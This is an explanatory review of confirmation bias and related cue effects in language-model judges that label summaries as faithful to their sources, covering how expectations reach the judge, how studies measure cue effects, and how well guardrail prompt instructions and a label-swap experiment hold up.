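# Confirmation bias in language-model judgements and prompt guardrails against it

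## Judging a summary against its source, and how expectations enter

Confirmation bias in a language-model judge is a tendency to favour the verdict that something has already led the judge to expect. A judge here is a language model that a developer has asked to label, score or rank a text. Judges are commonly used to check whether a summary is faithful to its source document, since models now produce summaries faster than people can check them. Besides the document and the summary, the judge's prompt often contains other material, such as an earlier reviewer's opinion, a score from a cheaper model, or a question worded as if an error were certain. If this material influences the verdict, the label no longer depends only on how well the summary matches the document. Some developers add guardrail instructions intended to keep expectations out of the verdict, and researchers have begun to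 test whether these instructions work.

### The task

Suppose a local paper prints this (the example is invented):

> Marlow Road library reopened on Tuesday after eleven months of repairs. The council paid half of the £2.4 million cost. The children's room will stay shut until March.

A model then summarises it:

> Marlow Road library has reopened after repairs that cost the council £2.4 million. The children's room opens in March.

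The two texts form a source-summary pair, which the judge receives in one prompt. The source supports the summary's first two claims, that the library has reopened and that the repairs cost £2.4 million. The third claim, that the council paid the whole cost, is wrong because it paid half. The fourth, that the children's room opens in March, is probably fine, though a strict reader could object that "shut until March" does not guarantee an opening on any particular day. A summary is faithful only if its source supports every claim in it, so the right label is "unfaithful", whatever the judge makes of the fourth claim.

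*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) judges a single claim, c, by whether a generic reader would affirm the sentence "According to the given doc, c is true". A claim fails if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or cannot be verified from it.

Because one bad claim fails the whole summary, the label is fragile. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with an annotator who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. If those disagreements were independent, a five-sentence summary would have a 41 to 54% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in difficult summaries, which would lower the figure. Still, a judge has many chances to err on a long summary, and a slight shift in its strictness can change the label for the whole summary.

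Faithful does not mean true. Add to the summary that the library dates from 1936, and suppose that it does. The addition is true and also unfaithful, because the article never mentions the date. Now suppose instead that the reporter got the cost wrong and the summary repeats the mistake. That claim is false and perfectly faithful. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria formally. For a text *a* and a reference *R*, with 1 standing for "hallucinated":

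- faithfulness label = 1 if *a* contains some claim that *R* does not support;
- factual-correctness label = 1 if *a* contains some claim that *R* contradicts, or some specific claim that is false.

Lack of support is the weaker condition, and the 1936 sentence scores 1 on faithfulness but 0 on factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues worked with 900 question-answer pairs that human annotators had labelled for truth. For most combinations of judge and answering model, replacing a faithfulness-style prompt with a factual-correctness prompt brought the judge closer to the annotators. Their data contain no summaries, and a summary judge should assess faithfulness to the source rather than factual correctness. Their results still show that the same judge applies a different standard when the prompt describes a different one, so a vague prompt can lead a judge to apply the wrong standard.

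Some judges choose between two summaries instead of labelling each one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, gave nine small models an article and two summaries of it and asked which was best. Such choices cannot yield an error rate, because both summaries may be unfaithful, or neither. Asking for the "best" summary can also reward style. The larger models tended to pick whichever summary came last, and the smaller ones whichever came first. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, made the choice less ambiguous by ranking the criteria, with faithfulness ahead of completeness and conciseness. Even so, OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 models they tried, picked the right response in both orders only about 55% of the time.

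Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, nevertheless preferred pairwise comparisons for most of their tests, because they worried that a judge scoring one answer with nothing to compare it to is easily swayed by context. That worry applies less here, since a judge can compare a summary with its source. In any case, results from one format transfer only loosely to the other. A cue that tips a close choice between two decent summaries may be far too weak to change a clear "faithful" verdict to "unfaithful".

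### Accuracy when nothing points to an answer

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the best systems averaged about 79.5% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 human-labelled claims. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims that the judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson sell one of the two leading systems, but the other, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, has almost the same average on the public leaderboard. Four of the benchmark's eleven datasets consist of summaries.

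Plain accuracy overstates a judge's skill when errors are rare. In AggreFact-CNN, the set of multi-sentence news summaries, annotators found 57 unsupported claims among 558, so a judge that passed every claim would be right 90% of the time without catching any errors. The six published systems with the highest overall averages score only 64 to 68% on this set in balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore reaches 76%, partly because it reads each summary one sentence at a time. Its 95% interval is wide, from 70 to 83%, because there are only 57 errors to find.

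The same caution applies to *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries. The models matched the existing labels 86 to 89% of the time. In the larger set, 18% of the summaries are labelled unfaithful, so answering "faithful" every time would score 82%. The labels are also open to dispute. Where both models disagreed with a label in the larger set, human adjudicators sided with the models in 87% of the cases they reviewed. But the adjudicators could see the models' verdicts and reasons as they decided, which could have biased them in the same way that an earlier verdict may bias a model.

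Two judges with the same score can also make opposite mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes summaries with answers to questions and descriptions of data. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's Decider both scored about 82.7% balanced accuracy, but gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, while Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. At those rates, in a batch where one summary in ten is unfaithful, gpt-6-sol would flag about 35% of the summaries and Decider about 10%. A high rate of flagged summaries is therefore not a sign that a cue has biased the judge. A cue's effect can be measured by comparing the same judge's results on the same texts with and without the cue.

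### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence to fit an expected answer. In the library example, it would affect how strictly a judge compares the claim about March with the same source text. A judge that expects a clean summary treats "opens in March" as a fair paraphrase, while a judge that expects errors treats it as an unsupported promise. The bias can also affect the search for evidence, if a judge that expects errors looks only for mismatches and stops at the first phrase that could pass for one.

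Several related effects produce similar-looking results. Anchoring is the shift of a score or label toward a value the judge has already seen. A judge that would have given the summary 4 out of 5 gives it 3 after seeing a 2, even if the 2 came from a random number generator. Framing is a change in the answer caused by the wording of the question, as when "Is every claim supported?" and "Which claims are unsupported?" lead to different verdicts on the same summary and source. Deference to authority is a change in the answer caused by the status of whoever gave an earlier opinion. A judge might find every claim supported and still answer "unfaithful" because a senior editor had said so. Sycophancy is agreement with the person the model is answering, expert or not.

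Researchers do not use these names consistently. Ye and colleagues test "authority bias" by adding an invented book citation to the answer under judgement, and they separately list "bandwagon bias", where the prompt states that 90% of people prefer one answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) treats the pull of an "Expert" label on a text as a shortcut bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show judges a note in which a domain expert has already passed or failed the work, and they call the result confirmation bias. But in one mechanism they describe, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then drops it to agree with the expert, which most people would call deference.

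If a note from a senior editor changes a judge's verdict from "faithful" to "unfaithful", the judge may have read the summary more harshly, deferred to the editor, or moved toward the label it had just seen. The changed verdict alone does not show which of these occurred. The judge's written explanation is weak evidence too, because *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies in which models relied on cues in the prompt and left them out of their stated reasoning. The cause hardly matters to someone who only wants an accurate error rate, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. An instruction to check every claim carefully might help a judge that searched selectively, but would do little for one that had found the right answer and set it aside.

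### How an expectation reaches the judge

The simplest way for expectations to enter is through a label on the text, such as a line giving its author or date. Labels like "written by an expert" or "written by an AI" have no bearing on whether the source supports a claim. A label of this kind is an expectation cue, meaning anything in the prompt that suggests an answer without being evidence about the text being judged.

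It is hard to word the question without giving the model some cue. Atasoy and colleagues planted no hint in their ordinary prompt, but they still told the model that it was an expert in hallucination detection and asked it to "Check if the following summary contains any hallucinations." The model then had to copy out the offending words or write "none". A prompt built around finding errors may make some judges more likely to find them. It did not affect the two models equally, since Gemini flagged far more summaries than GPT did under identical wording. An uncued run therefore lacks the particular cue under study, but it is not necessarily neutral in every respect.

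Earlier verdicts reach a judge when a pipeline passes on another judge's score, or when a developer leaves a previous label in the record. A less obvious source of bias is the set of labelled examples that developers often put in the prompt to show the judge what to do. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the mix of those labels on two question-answering datasets. With examples skewed toward acceptance, the judge accepted 86% and 83% of new answers, which was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. An equal skew toward rejection left the acceptance rate within 1.5 points of the consensus. Examples can therefore bias a judge even when the prompt contains no opinion about the item being judged, and cues may not have equally strong effects in both directions.

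Reviewers' notes are usually meant to help. Brown and colleagues mention comments from a human reviewer, a triage label from a quick first screening, and a rubric that anticipates a particular failure. All can save work when they are right. In a summary pipeline, the equivalent might be a remark that the batch came from an unreliable model.

The last route is the judge's own knowledge, which needs no cue in the prompt. A model that learned the library's date during training may accept the 1936 sentence even though the article never gives the date. Deleting a line from the prompt cannot remove this kind of expectation, so researchers have to alter the source or the summary to measure it.

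### The same item with and without the cue

To isolate the effect of a cue in the prompt, researchers run the same judge on the same item twice and change only the cue. Ye and colleagues write the two results as *y* = LLM(*P*) and *ŷ* = LLM(*P̂*), where *P* is the original prompt and *P̂* is the prompt after a change that leaves the correct answer unchanged. They count any difference between *y* and *ŷ* as bias.

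A changed verdict on a single item doesn't show that the cue caused the change, because judges also give different verdicts on identical prompts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times and found that accuracy against human labels varied much more between runs for Llama 3.1 than for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. To deal with this noise, Brown and colleagues judge each item three times with the cue and three times without, and take the majority verdict from each set. They point the cue against the uncued majority. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the changes that chance alone would produce. Averaged over twelve tests in Ye and colleagues' format, the median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. Newer models still seem to have the problem, although that format also covers biases unrelated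 to expectation, such as a preference for longer answers.

The cue also has to be uninformative. It is sensible to move toward the opinion of a reviewer who is usually right, so experimenters plant notes that are false or assigned at random. Notes about base rates are a harder case. "A third of these summaries contain errors" might be true, and a judge unsure about the March claim could reasonably take it into account. But the label is supposed to record what this source supports, which does not depend on how many other summaries contain errors.

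Where the correct labels are known, Brown and colleagues separate the changes by direction. A harmful flip is a verdict that was correct in the uncued run and becomes wrong when the cue is added, and a helpful flip is the reverse. The harmful flip rate is a share of the verdicts that started out correct, while the helpful flip rate is a share of those that started out wrong, so one rate cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

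In this made-up example, 100 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful to their sources. Without a cue, the judge catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 faithful ones, so it reports 125 unfaithful summaries, or 12.5%. Someone then adds a note that errors are likely. The note flips 10% of the 855 correct "faithful" verdicts, about 86, and changes nothing else.

| | Uncued run | With the note |
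|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Unfaithful, missed | 20 | 20 |
| Faithful, wrongly flagged | 45 | 131 |
| Faithful, passed | 855 | 769 |
| Reported as unfaithful | 125 (12.5%) | 211 (about 21%) |

The reported rate has risen by more than two-thirds although no summary has changed. The flags are also less reliable, with 80 of 125 (64%) correct in the uncued run and 80 of 211 (38%) correct with the note.

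The damage is this large because faithful summaries far outnumber unfaithful ones. The example is realistic in this respect, since AggreFact-CNN has almost the same proportion of errors. Helpful flips could not make up for the damage. If the note had also led the judge to catch half of the 20 errors it had missed, the helpful flip rate would be about 15% (10 of the 65 verdicts that started out wrong) and the harmful rate about 9% (86 of the 935 that started out correct). The judge would still have gained only 10 correct verdicts and lost 86.

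A note describing the summaries as faithful would have the opposite effect, and the reported rate would barely reflect the harm. If the note flipped 10% of the 80 correct "unfaithful" verdicts, the reported rate would fall only from 12.5% to 11.7%, but the number of unfaithful summaries getting through would rise from 20 to 28.

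## What guardrail instructions ask the judge to do

Guardrail instructions differ mainly in how much they leave to the judge. Some only state a goal, such as impartiality. Others prescribe a step that a developer can check in the output, such as copying out a sentence from the source. To compare them, take the library summary again and correct the cost, so that the only doubtful claim left is "The children's room opens in March", where the article has "will stay shut until March". Now add a line to the prompt: "A previous reviewer marked this summary unfaithful." The line is not evidence about the article, but it could easily tip a verdict that turns on one ambiguous phrase. (Instructions quoted below without a named source are made-up examples.)

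### Goals and warnings

The simplest guardrail is a request for impartiality, such as "Judge objectively and without bias." A developer who writes this assumes that the model can already judge the claim on the source alone and only needs a reminder. But the request doesn't identify the reviewer's line as a problem or give any guidance on how to interpret "shut until March". A judge that has read the phrase harshly because of that line could still consider its reading objective.

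A more specific guardrail warns the judge about a named bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt that warns of bandwagon bias, "the tendency to conform to the majority opinion or popular consensus". Describing the bias is meant to help the judge correct for it. However, the developer has to guess the right bias in advance, and a warning about majorities may do nothing to reduce the influence of a single reviewer.

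The judge also cannot determine how large a correction to make. *Reactance to Transgressors*, a psychology paper on how people in authority set penalties, cites earlier findings that people often overcorrect when alerted to a possible bias. A judge that overcorrected here would pass the March claim because the reviewer had rejected the summary, so its verdict would still depend on the reviewer. A later section covers the measured effects of such warnings.

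### Setting information aside

An instruction like "Disregard any earlier verdict" targets the problem, but it is harder to follow than it looks. The judge has to give the verdict it would have given without seeing the earlier one, even though the earlier one is in its prompt.

People face the same difficulty in court. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe a classic study where mock jurors heard unflattering information about a defendant and were then told to ignore it because it was inadmissible. The jurors still thought the defendant more aggressive, but they were no more likely to convict than jurors who had never heard the information. If models behaved similarly, an instruction to ignore information might keep bias out of a two-way label but leave it in a 1-to-5 score or in the tone of the explanation. *Grounded but Not Immune*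 cites earlier studies in which appeals to authority raised model judges' scores even when the prompt included arguments against those appeals.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) sets out a clean way to measure what an ignore instruction does. The task is prediction rather than judging. A model estimates how likely an outcome is, on a scale up to 100, under several conditions, including these:

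- F: the model does not yet know the outcome;
- HP: the model learns the outcome and then reconstructs what it would have predicted;
- HI: the same as HP, plus an instruction to set the outcome aside and predict "from the situation alone".

HP − F is the shift caused by knowing the outcome, and HI − F is the shift that remains despite the instruction. The difference between them, HP − HI, is the instruction's effect. The paper averages each quantity over two possible outcomes per item. If the estimates were 40 for F, 65 for HP and 50 for HI, knowing the outcome would move the model's estimate by 25 points, and the instruction would remove 15 of them. A developer could test the library summary with the same three runs: without the reviewer's line, with it, and with both the line and the instruction. Without the first run, the developer could see that the instruction changed the result but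 not how much bias was left.

### Not presuming an answer

Some cues are assumptions built into the question. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives the example "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which presupposes that eating them is harmful. "List the errors in this summary" similarly presupposes that the summary contains errors. The usual countermeasure is to add a sentence such as "The summary may or may not contain errors."

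That sentence concerns the judge's starting expectation, which is easy to confuse with its strictness. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, keeps the two apart with some standard decision theory. Let H be the hypothesis that the summary contains an error and D the evidence from comparing it with the source. Then

p(H|D) = [p(D|H) / p(D)] × p(H),

where p(H) is the probability of an error before the comparison. A line such as "errors are likely" raises p(H), and the guardrail is an attempt to stop it from doing so. To turn the probability into a verdict, the judge also needs a threshold. In MacCoun's simple version it is

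p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)],

where u(FP) is the cost of flagging a faithful summary and u(FN) the cost of missing an unfaithful one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge should flag anything above 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.2. A judge that puts the chance of an error in the March claim at 0.3 would pass the summary in the first case and flag it in the second, without having read the evidence any differently.

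Language models may not compute anything like this, but the formulas show how the wording can go wrong. "When in doubt, flag it" is a legitimate decision about whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm. "Assume the summary is faithful unless you find an error" could express the same kind of decision or an expectation about how likely errors are, and a judge might take it as a reason to check less carefully. It also fits poorly with the definition of faithfulness. "Do not presume an error" should never turn into "give unsupported claims the benefit of the doubt", which would let the 1936 date through.

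### Steps before the verdict

Other guardrails prescribe a procedure. The most common has the judge quote evidence first: "For each claim, copy the source sentence that supports it, then give your verdict." A language model writes its answer in order, with each word depending on the words before it, so the quotation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. An explanation written after the verdict is likely to justify whatever the judge has already written. *Faithful or Fabricated?* makes this point about judges that compare summaries, noting that the labels that can influence their verdicts can also influence the explanations they give afterwards.

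Quoting first would catch the 1936 date, since the judge would have no sentence to copy. It would help less with the March claim, because the judge would copy "The children's room will stay shut until March" and still have to decide whether that is close enough while seeing the reviewer's line. A model that reasons at length before answering may also have reached a verdict before it starts quoting.

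A developer can also have the judge argue the opposite case, for instance with "Give the best case that this summary is faithful and the best case that it is not, then decide." This directly targets confirmation bias because a judge that expects an error must write down how "opens in March" could be faithful before rejecting it. Axt and To list increased uncertainty as one reason the technique may work in people. More uncertainty helps when the judge is too sure of a doubtful verdict. But a judge required to defend the original summary's erroneous claim that the council was paying the full £2.4 million might abandon a correct verdict. A later section covers a variant that gives opposite positions to separate judges.

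### Permission to answer "unclear"

If a judge must label the March claim either "faithful" or "unfaithful" and can't tell which it is, the reviewer's line can decide the label. An "unclear" option lets the judge say that it can't tell.

A forced choice can look more decisive than the evidence behind it. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners when asked which answer was better, but on average about 14% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority for that pair.

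Models can use a third option well when the cases are clear. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), seven model judges graded 330 answers as correct, incorrect or making no choice. All seven scored at least 96.7%, while a rule-based grader that could not abstain scored 63.3%. However, the cases were constructed to have known grades, and it is easier to notice that an answer makes no choice than to decide that a source leaves a question open.

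For summaries, the "unclear" option also needs a careful definition. The claim that the library dates from 1936 should fail because the article does not establish the date, but the instruction "Answer 'unclear' if the source does not settle it" would have the judge mark it unclear. "Unclear" is for claims like the one about March, where the source covers the matter but its wording allows two readings. A developer then has to decide whether to count unclear cases as failures, send them to a person or exclude them, since this choice can raise or lower the error rate.

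### Removing the cue

All of these instructions leave the reviewer's line in the prompt and rely on the judge to handle it properly. The developer hopes that the judge will be cue-invariant. *Faithful or Fabricated?* defines a judge as cue-invariant if its ranking and explanation stay the same when cues that carry no evidence, such as labels, change but the source and summaries do not. If the developer deletes the reviewer's line instead, the verdict cannot depend on what the reviewer thought, however suggestible the judge is.

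Deletion has limits too, because it doesn't change the wording of the question or what the model learned in training. It may also remove something useful from a reviewer's note, such as "check the opening date". One solution is to record the judge's verdict without the note, then show it the note and send the summary to a person if the verdict changes. This requires a second run but preserves a verdict made without the cue.

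Google's advice on auditing judges also relies more on how the evaluation is set up than on instructions to the judge. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company recommends running evaluations repeatedly, comparing the results with human experts' judgements, using separate judges for separate criteria, and using at least two different models.

### Guardrail wording in published prompts

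The standard prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* already includes a request for impartiality: "The selection should be objective and free from bias." The guardrail version adds warnings about named biases and leaves the rest unchanged. Comparing the two prompts can therefore show the effect of the warnings, but not of the request for impartiality, which both contain. The judge's task is to choose the best answer to mathematical and factual questions, so the results for the warnings would apply only loosely to source-summary pairs.

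*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses the same reconstruction question with and without its ignore instruction, so the instruction's effect is easier to isolate. But the model in that study is recalling a forecast and has no document to check a claim against.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) is closer to summary labelling, because its judges decide whether a retrieved source supports a claim. To limit judge bias, the researchers calibrated the judges through human review and used a rubric that confines them to "specific factual criteria" rather than overall quality. In principle, a narrow rubric leaves less room for expectations to affect the judgement. Such a rubric could not have settled the March claim, which is ambiguous even though it is about a specific fact.

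Comparing verdicts with and without a guardrail is not enough to test it, because some of the apparent effect may come from rewording alone. Yagubyan also rewrote the judging prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The test covered only ten questions, with pairs of answers chosen to be close, so the figure would probably be lower for clear-cut summaries.

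*CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, offers a partial solution. Its paired prompts share surrounding instructions and differ only in whether they encourage or discourage biased reasoning. For the library summary, one prompt might describe earlier reviews as "often a useful guide" and the other as "often a poor guide". A difference between the two sets of verdicts would come from what the sentence means rather than from its presence. The developer would still need to compare both sets with the uncued run to find out which was closer.

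### Experiments on people

The idea that "consider the opposite" should work better than "be unbiased" comes from psychology. The background is a 1979 experiment, described by MacCoun, in which researchers gave two fictitious studies to 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. One study found that capital punishment deters murder, and the other found that it does not. The students thought better of whichever study agreed with them, even though the researchers had swapped the two studies' methods for half of the group. After reading both studies, both sides' views became more extreme.

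Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, then compared remedies in two experiments, one on this kind of biased reading and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either by instructing them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, which is few for several conditions. Altering the materials is also closer to rewriting a judge's prompt than to adding an instruction.

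Later versions sometimes combine the two remedies. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, a study of how people present themselves to an automated assessor, the same passage told participants to "write down some reasons for why and how you could be wrong" and to imagine they were trying to be as unbiased as possible. If a combined instruction like this works, the result doesn't show which half was responsible.

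Debiasing techniques have had mixed results in people. Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield (2009), in *Giving Debiasing Away*, found that considering the opposite was "at least somewhat effective" across several studies. Teaching people about specific biases, the nearest human equivalent of a named-bias warning, helped in some studies but not in others. They also describe a bias blind spot, in which people readily see confirmation bias in others but not in themselves.

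A more recent experiment, *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 people a mock police investigation with an innocent suspect. Encouraging them to try to falsify their beliefs did not make their ratings of the suspect's guilt more accurate, and neither did encouraging them to focus on the evidence rather than the suspect. Nearly all of them passed the attention checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief, which may also be a problem for one-sentence guardrails in a judge's prompt.

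Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a setup closer to a judge with an earlier verdict in its prompt. They had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants first gave their own probabilities. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

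The research questions did not help. Participants who had them got 73% right and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone got 75%. On average, both groups became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken that as support for its answer.

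In a smaller preliminary experiment, with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants the model's arguments for both answers. That group got 73% right, those who could only chat with the model got 69%, and the model alone got 75%. They report no overall advantage for either approach.

They attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the study's design can't establish it. Every participant saw the model's answer before researching the questions, so the study has no equivalent of an uncued run. Hard questions and misleading search results could have caused some of the drift. The participants' explanations are still useful, because "I found nothing against it" is the wrong test for whether a summary is faithful. An instruction to quote the sentence that supports each claim at least requires the judge to check for support.

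### From people to models

Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers who use language models as judges should also consider confirmation bias. Their suggestion is a reason to test models, but it does not predict the results. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* notes that models "lack beliefs in the human sense", and so defines their confirmation bias by behaviour, as a tendency to amplify the framing or assumptions of a prompt. The students in the 1979 experiment already had convictions about the death penalty that no experimenter could remove, whereas a judge's expectation may come from one line of text that a developer can delete. An instruction that loosens a long-held conviction may work quite differently, or not at all, on a model that is following a cue.

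Some remedies for confirmation bias in people also help models on tasks other than judging. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested eleven language models on a puzzle in which the model has to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and being told whether each one fits. The models tended to propose sequences that would confirm their current guess. Instructions developed for people, such as considering counterexamples, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

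That is a sizeable gain, but in the puzzle the model chooses which evidence to collect, and better choices produce better evidence. A summary judge already has the whole source. Looking for counterexamples could help it find a contradiction it would otherwise have missed, but if the judge is already biased towards finding errors, it might only become harsher. To counter that bias, it would need to consider that the summary is faithful, so an instruction borrowed from the puzzle would reinforce the bias instead.

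## Labels that say who wrote a summary

Summaries often reach a judge with a label showing who wrote them, such as a model's name in a filename or column heading. Researchers can easily test the effect of these labels by swapping them and leaving the texts unchanged. *Faithful or Fabricated?* did this with pairs of summaries, each pair drawn from one source document. It also tested the quote-first guardrail by comparing an ordinary judging prompt with one that makes the judge quote evidence before scoring. However, its judges picked the better summary in each pair and never labelled one as faithful or unfaithful.

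### Pairs with nothing to choose between

The researchers collected new documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology because the standard summarisation datasets may have been in the models' training data. They first compared a language model's summaries with those of extractive systems, older programs that build a summary by copying sentences from the source. Judges chose the language model's summary at least 97% of the time. This left little room for a label to increase the preference, and the language model's summaries may in fact have been better.

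To isolate the label, the researchers then used equal-content pairs, in which one language model writes two paraphrases with the same meaning. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Each judge saw 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

- no labels;
- "true" labels, with candidate 1 marked "LLM" (a language model) and candidate 2 marked "TradML" (traditional machine learning, meaning an extractive system);
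- swapped labels, with "LLM" on candidate 2 and "TradML" on candidate 1;
- an uninformative badge, which looks credible but has no bearing on quality;
- swapped labels followed by a correction, after which the judge answers again.

Even the "true" labels are only half true here, because a language model wrote both summaries.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. All are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers ran them at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers repeatable, so chance differences between runs should matter little.

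### Measuring the pull of a label

The paper's main measure compares each labelled condition with the unlabelled run. Let L be the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary marked "LLM", O the rise in the share for the other summary, and T the rise in the share of ties. A fall counts as zero. Then

label anchoring = L / (L + O + T + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that every net gain went to the answer the label favours, and 0 means that none did.

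With the direct prompt and no labels, for example, Llama chose candidate 1 in 470 of 1,000 pairs and candidate 2 in 530. With the same prompt and the "true" labels, it chose candidate 1 in 860 and candidate 2 in 140. L is therefore 0.39, O and T are 0, and label anchoring is 1.

With the evidence-first prompt, Qwen's verdicts for candidate 1 rose from 58 to 68, those for candidate 2 rose from 57 to 60, and its ties fell. L is 0.010, O is 0.003, and label anchoring is 0.77. Llama and Qwen have fairly close label anchoring scores, but the label moved 390 of Llama's verdicts and only about 10 of Qwen's, so L alone is the better guide to how much damage a label does.

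### Three prompts

The direct prompt asks the judge which summary is "better overall" and why, in brief. The criteria-first prompt also tells it to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first prompt, which the paper calls Proof-Before-Preference, the judge starts by writing notes on each criterion and quoting the exact words that support them. It may not give a verdict yet. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change. The summary with the higher total wins. All three prompts display the labels and allow a tie.

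This table gives the range across the five judges, calculated from the paper's raw counts:

| Prompt | Verdict | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Candidate 1 | 46–55% | 75–100% | 75–100% | 23–100% |
| Direct | Tie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Criteria first | Candidate 1 | 10–21% | 66–92% | 65–90% | 13–88% |
| Criteria first | Tie | 71–84% | 8–22% | 7–21% | 10–24% |
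| Evidence first | Candidate 1 | 3–9% | 4–9% | 4–9% | 4–10% |
| Evidence first | Tie | 82–94% | 83–93% | 82–92% | 82–93% |

Evidence-first verdicts barely changed under any label, but criteria-first verdicts changed greatly. Without labels, criteria-first judges recognised most of the pairs as ties. With the "true" labels, each of them declared 606 to 634 fewer ties per 1,000 pairs. Nearly all the pairs really were ties, so most of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

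The paper concludes that listing criteria amplifies the label's effect, and L was indeed higher with criteria (0.55 to 0.71) than without (0.29 to 0.49). But direct-verdict judges already chose candidate 1 about half the time, so a label could add only about 50 points, and three of the five judges reached that limit. Criteria-first judges began with mostly ties, so a label could shift their choices further. With the "true" labels showing, four of the five judges chose the "LLM" summary less often under the criteria-first prompt than under the direct one.

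A separate test gives better evidence that criteria can increase bias. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14% of verdicts moved toward it under the criteria-first prompt, compared with 4 to 11% under the direct prompt and at most 2% under the evidence-first prompt. Making one summary sound more confident had almost the same effect. These shifts are too small for the 50-point limit to explain the differences between prompts. Perhaps a longer summary looks more complete, and a criterion called "completeness" leads the judge to favour it.

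The criteria-first prompt may also be weaker than its description. According to the paper, it makes the judge write notes and scores before deciding. But the printed prompt only lists the criteria, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation. Testing it may therefore show the effect of listing criteria rather than of making the judge work through them.

### Swapped labels give the wrong pattern

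If the judges favoured whatever carried the "LLM" label, swapping the labels should have sent their verdicts to candidate 2. Under the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr instead chose candidate 1 in all 1,000 pairs with either arrangement, and Qwen chose it 750 times with either. Label anchoring is 1.00 for "true" labels and about 0 for swapped ones. That second figure is easy to misread as stability. By the raw counts, 26 to 49 verdicts in 100 still moved when the swapped labels appeared, all toward candidate 1 and away from the "LLM" label. (The paper's own breakdown puts the movement at 21 to 25, which doesn't match its counts.)

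A preference for language models cannot produce this pattern. Labels of any kind may instead strengthen a habit of choosing whichever summary the prompt calls "Summary 1". The badge results fit that idea for four judges, but Qwen did the opposite, choosing candidate 2 in 770 pairs. The researchers also say that they randomised the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled any such habit. If they did, only the labels distinguished candidate 1 from candidate 2, and swapping the labels should have reversed the result. The experiment shows that adding labels affects these judges' choices, but it is unclear what in the labels causes the effect.

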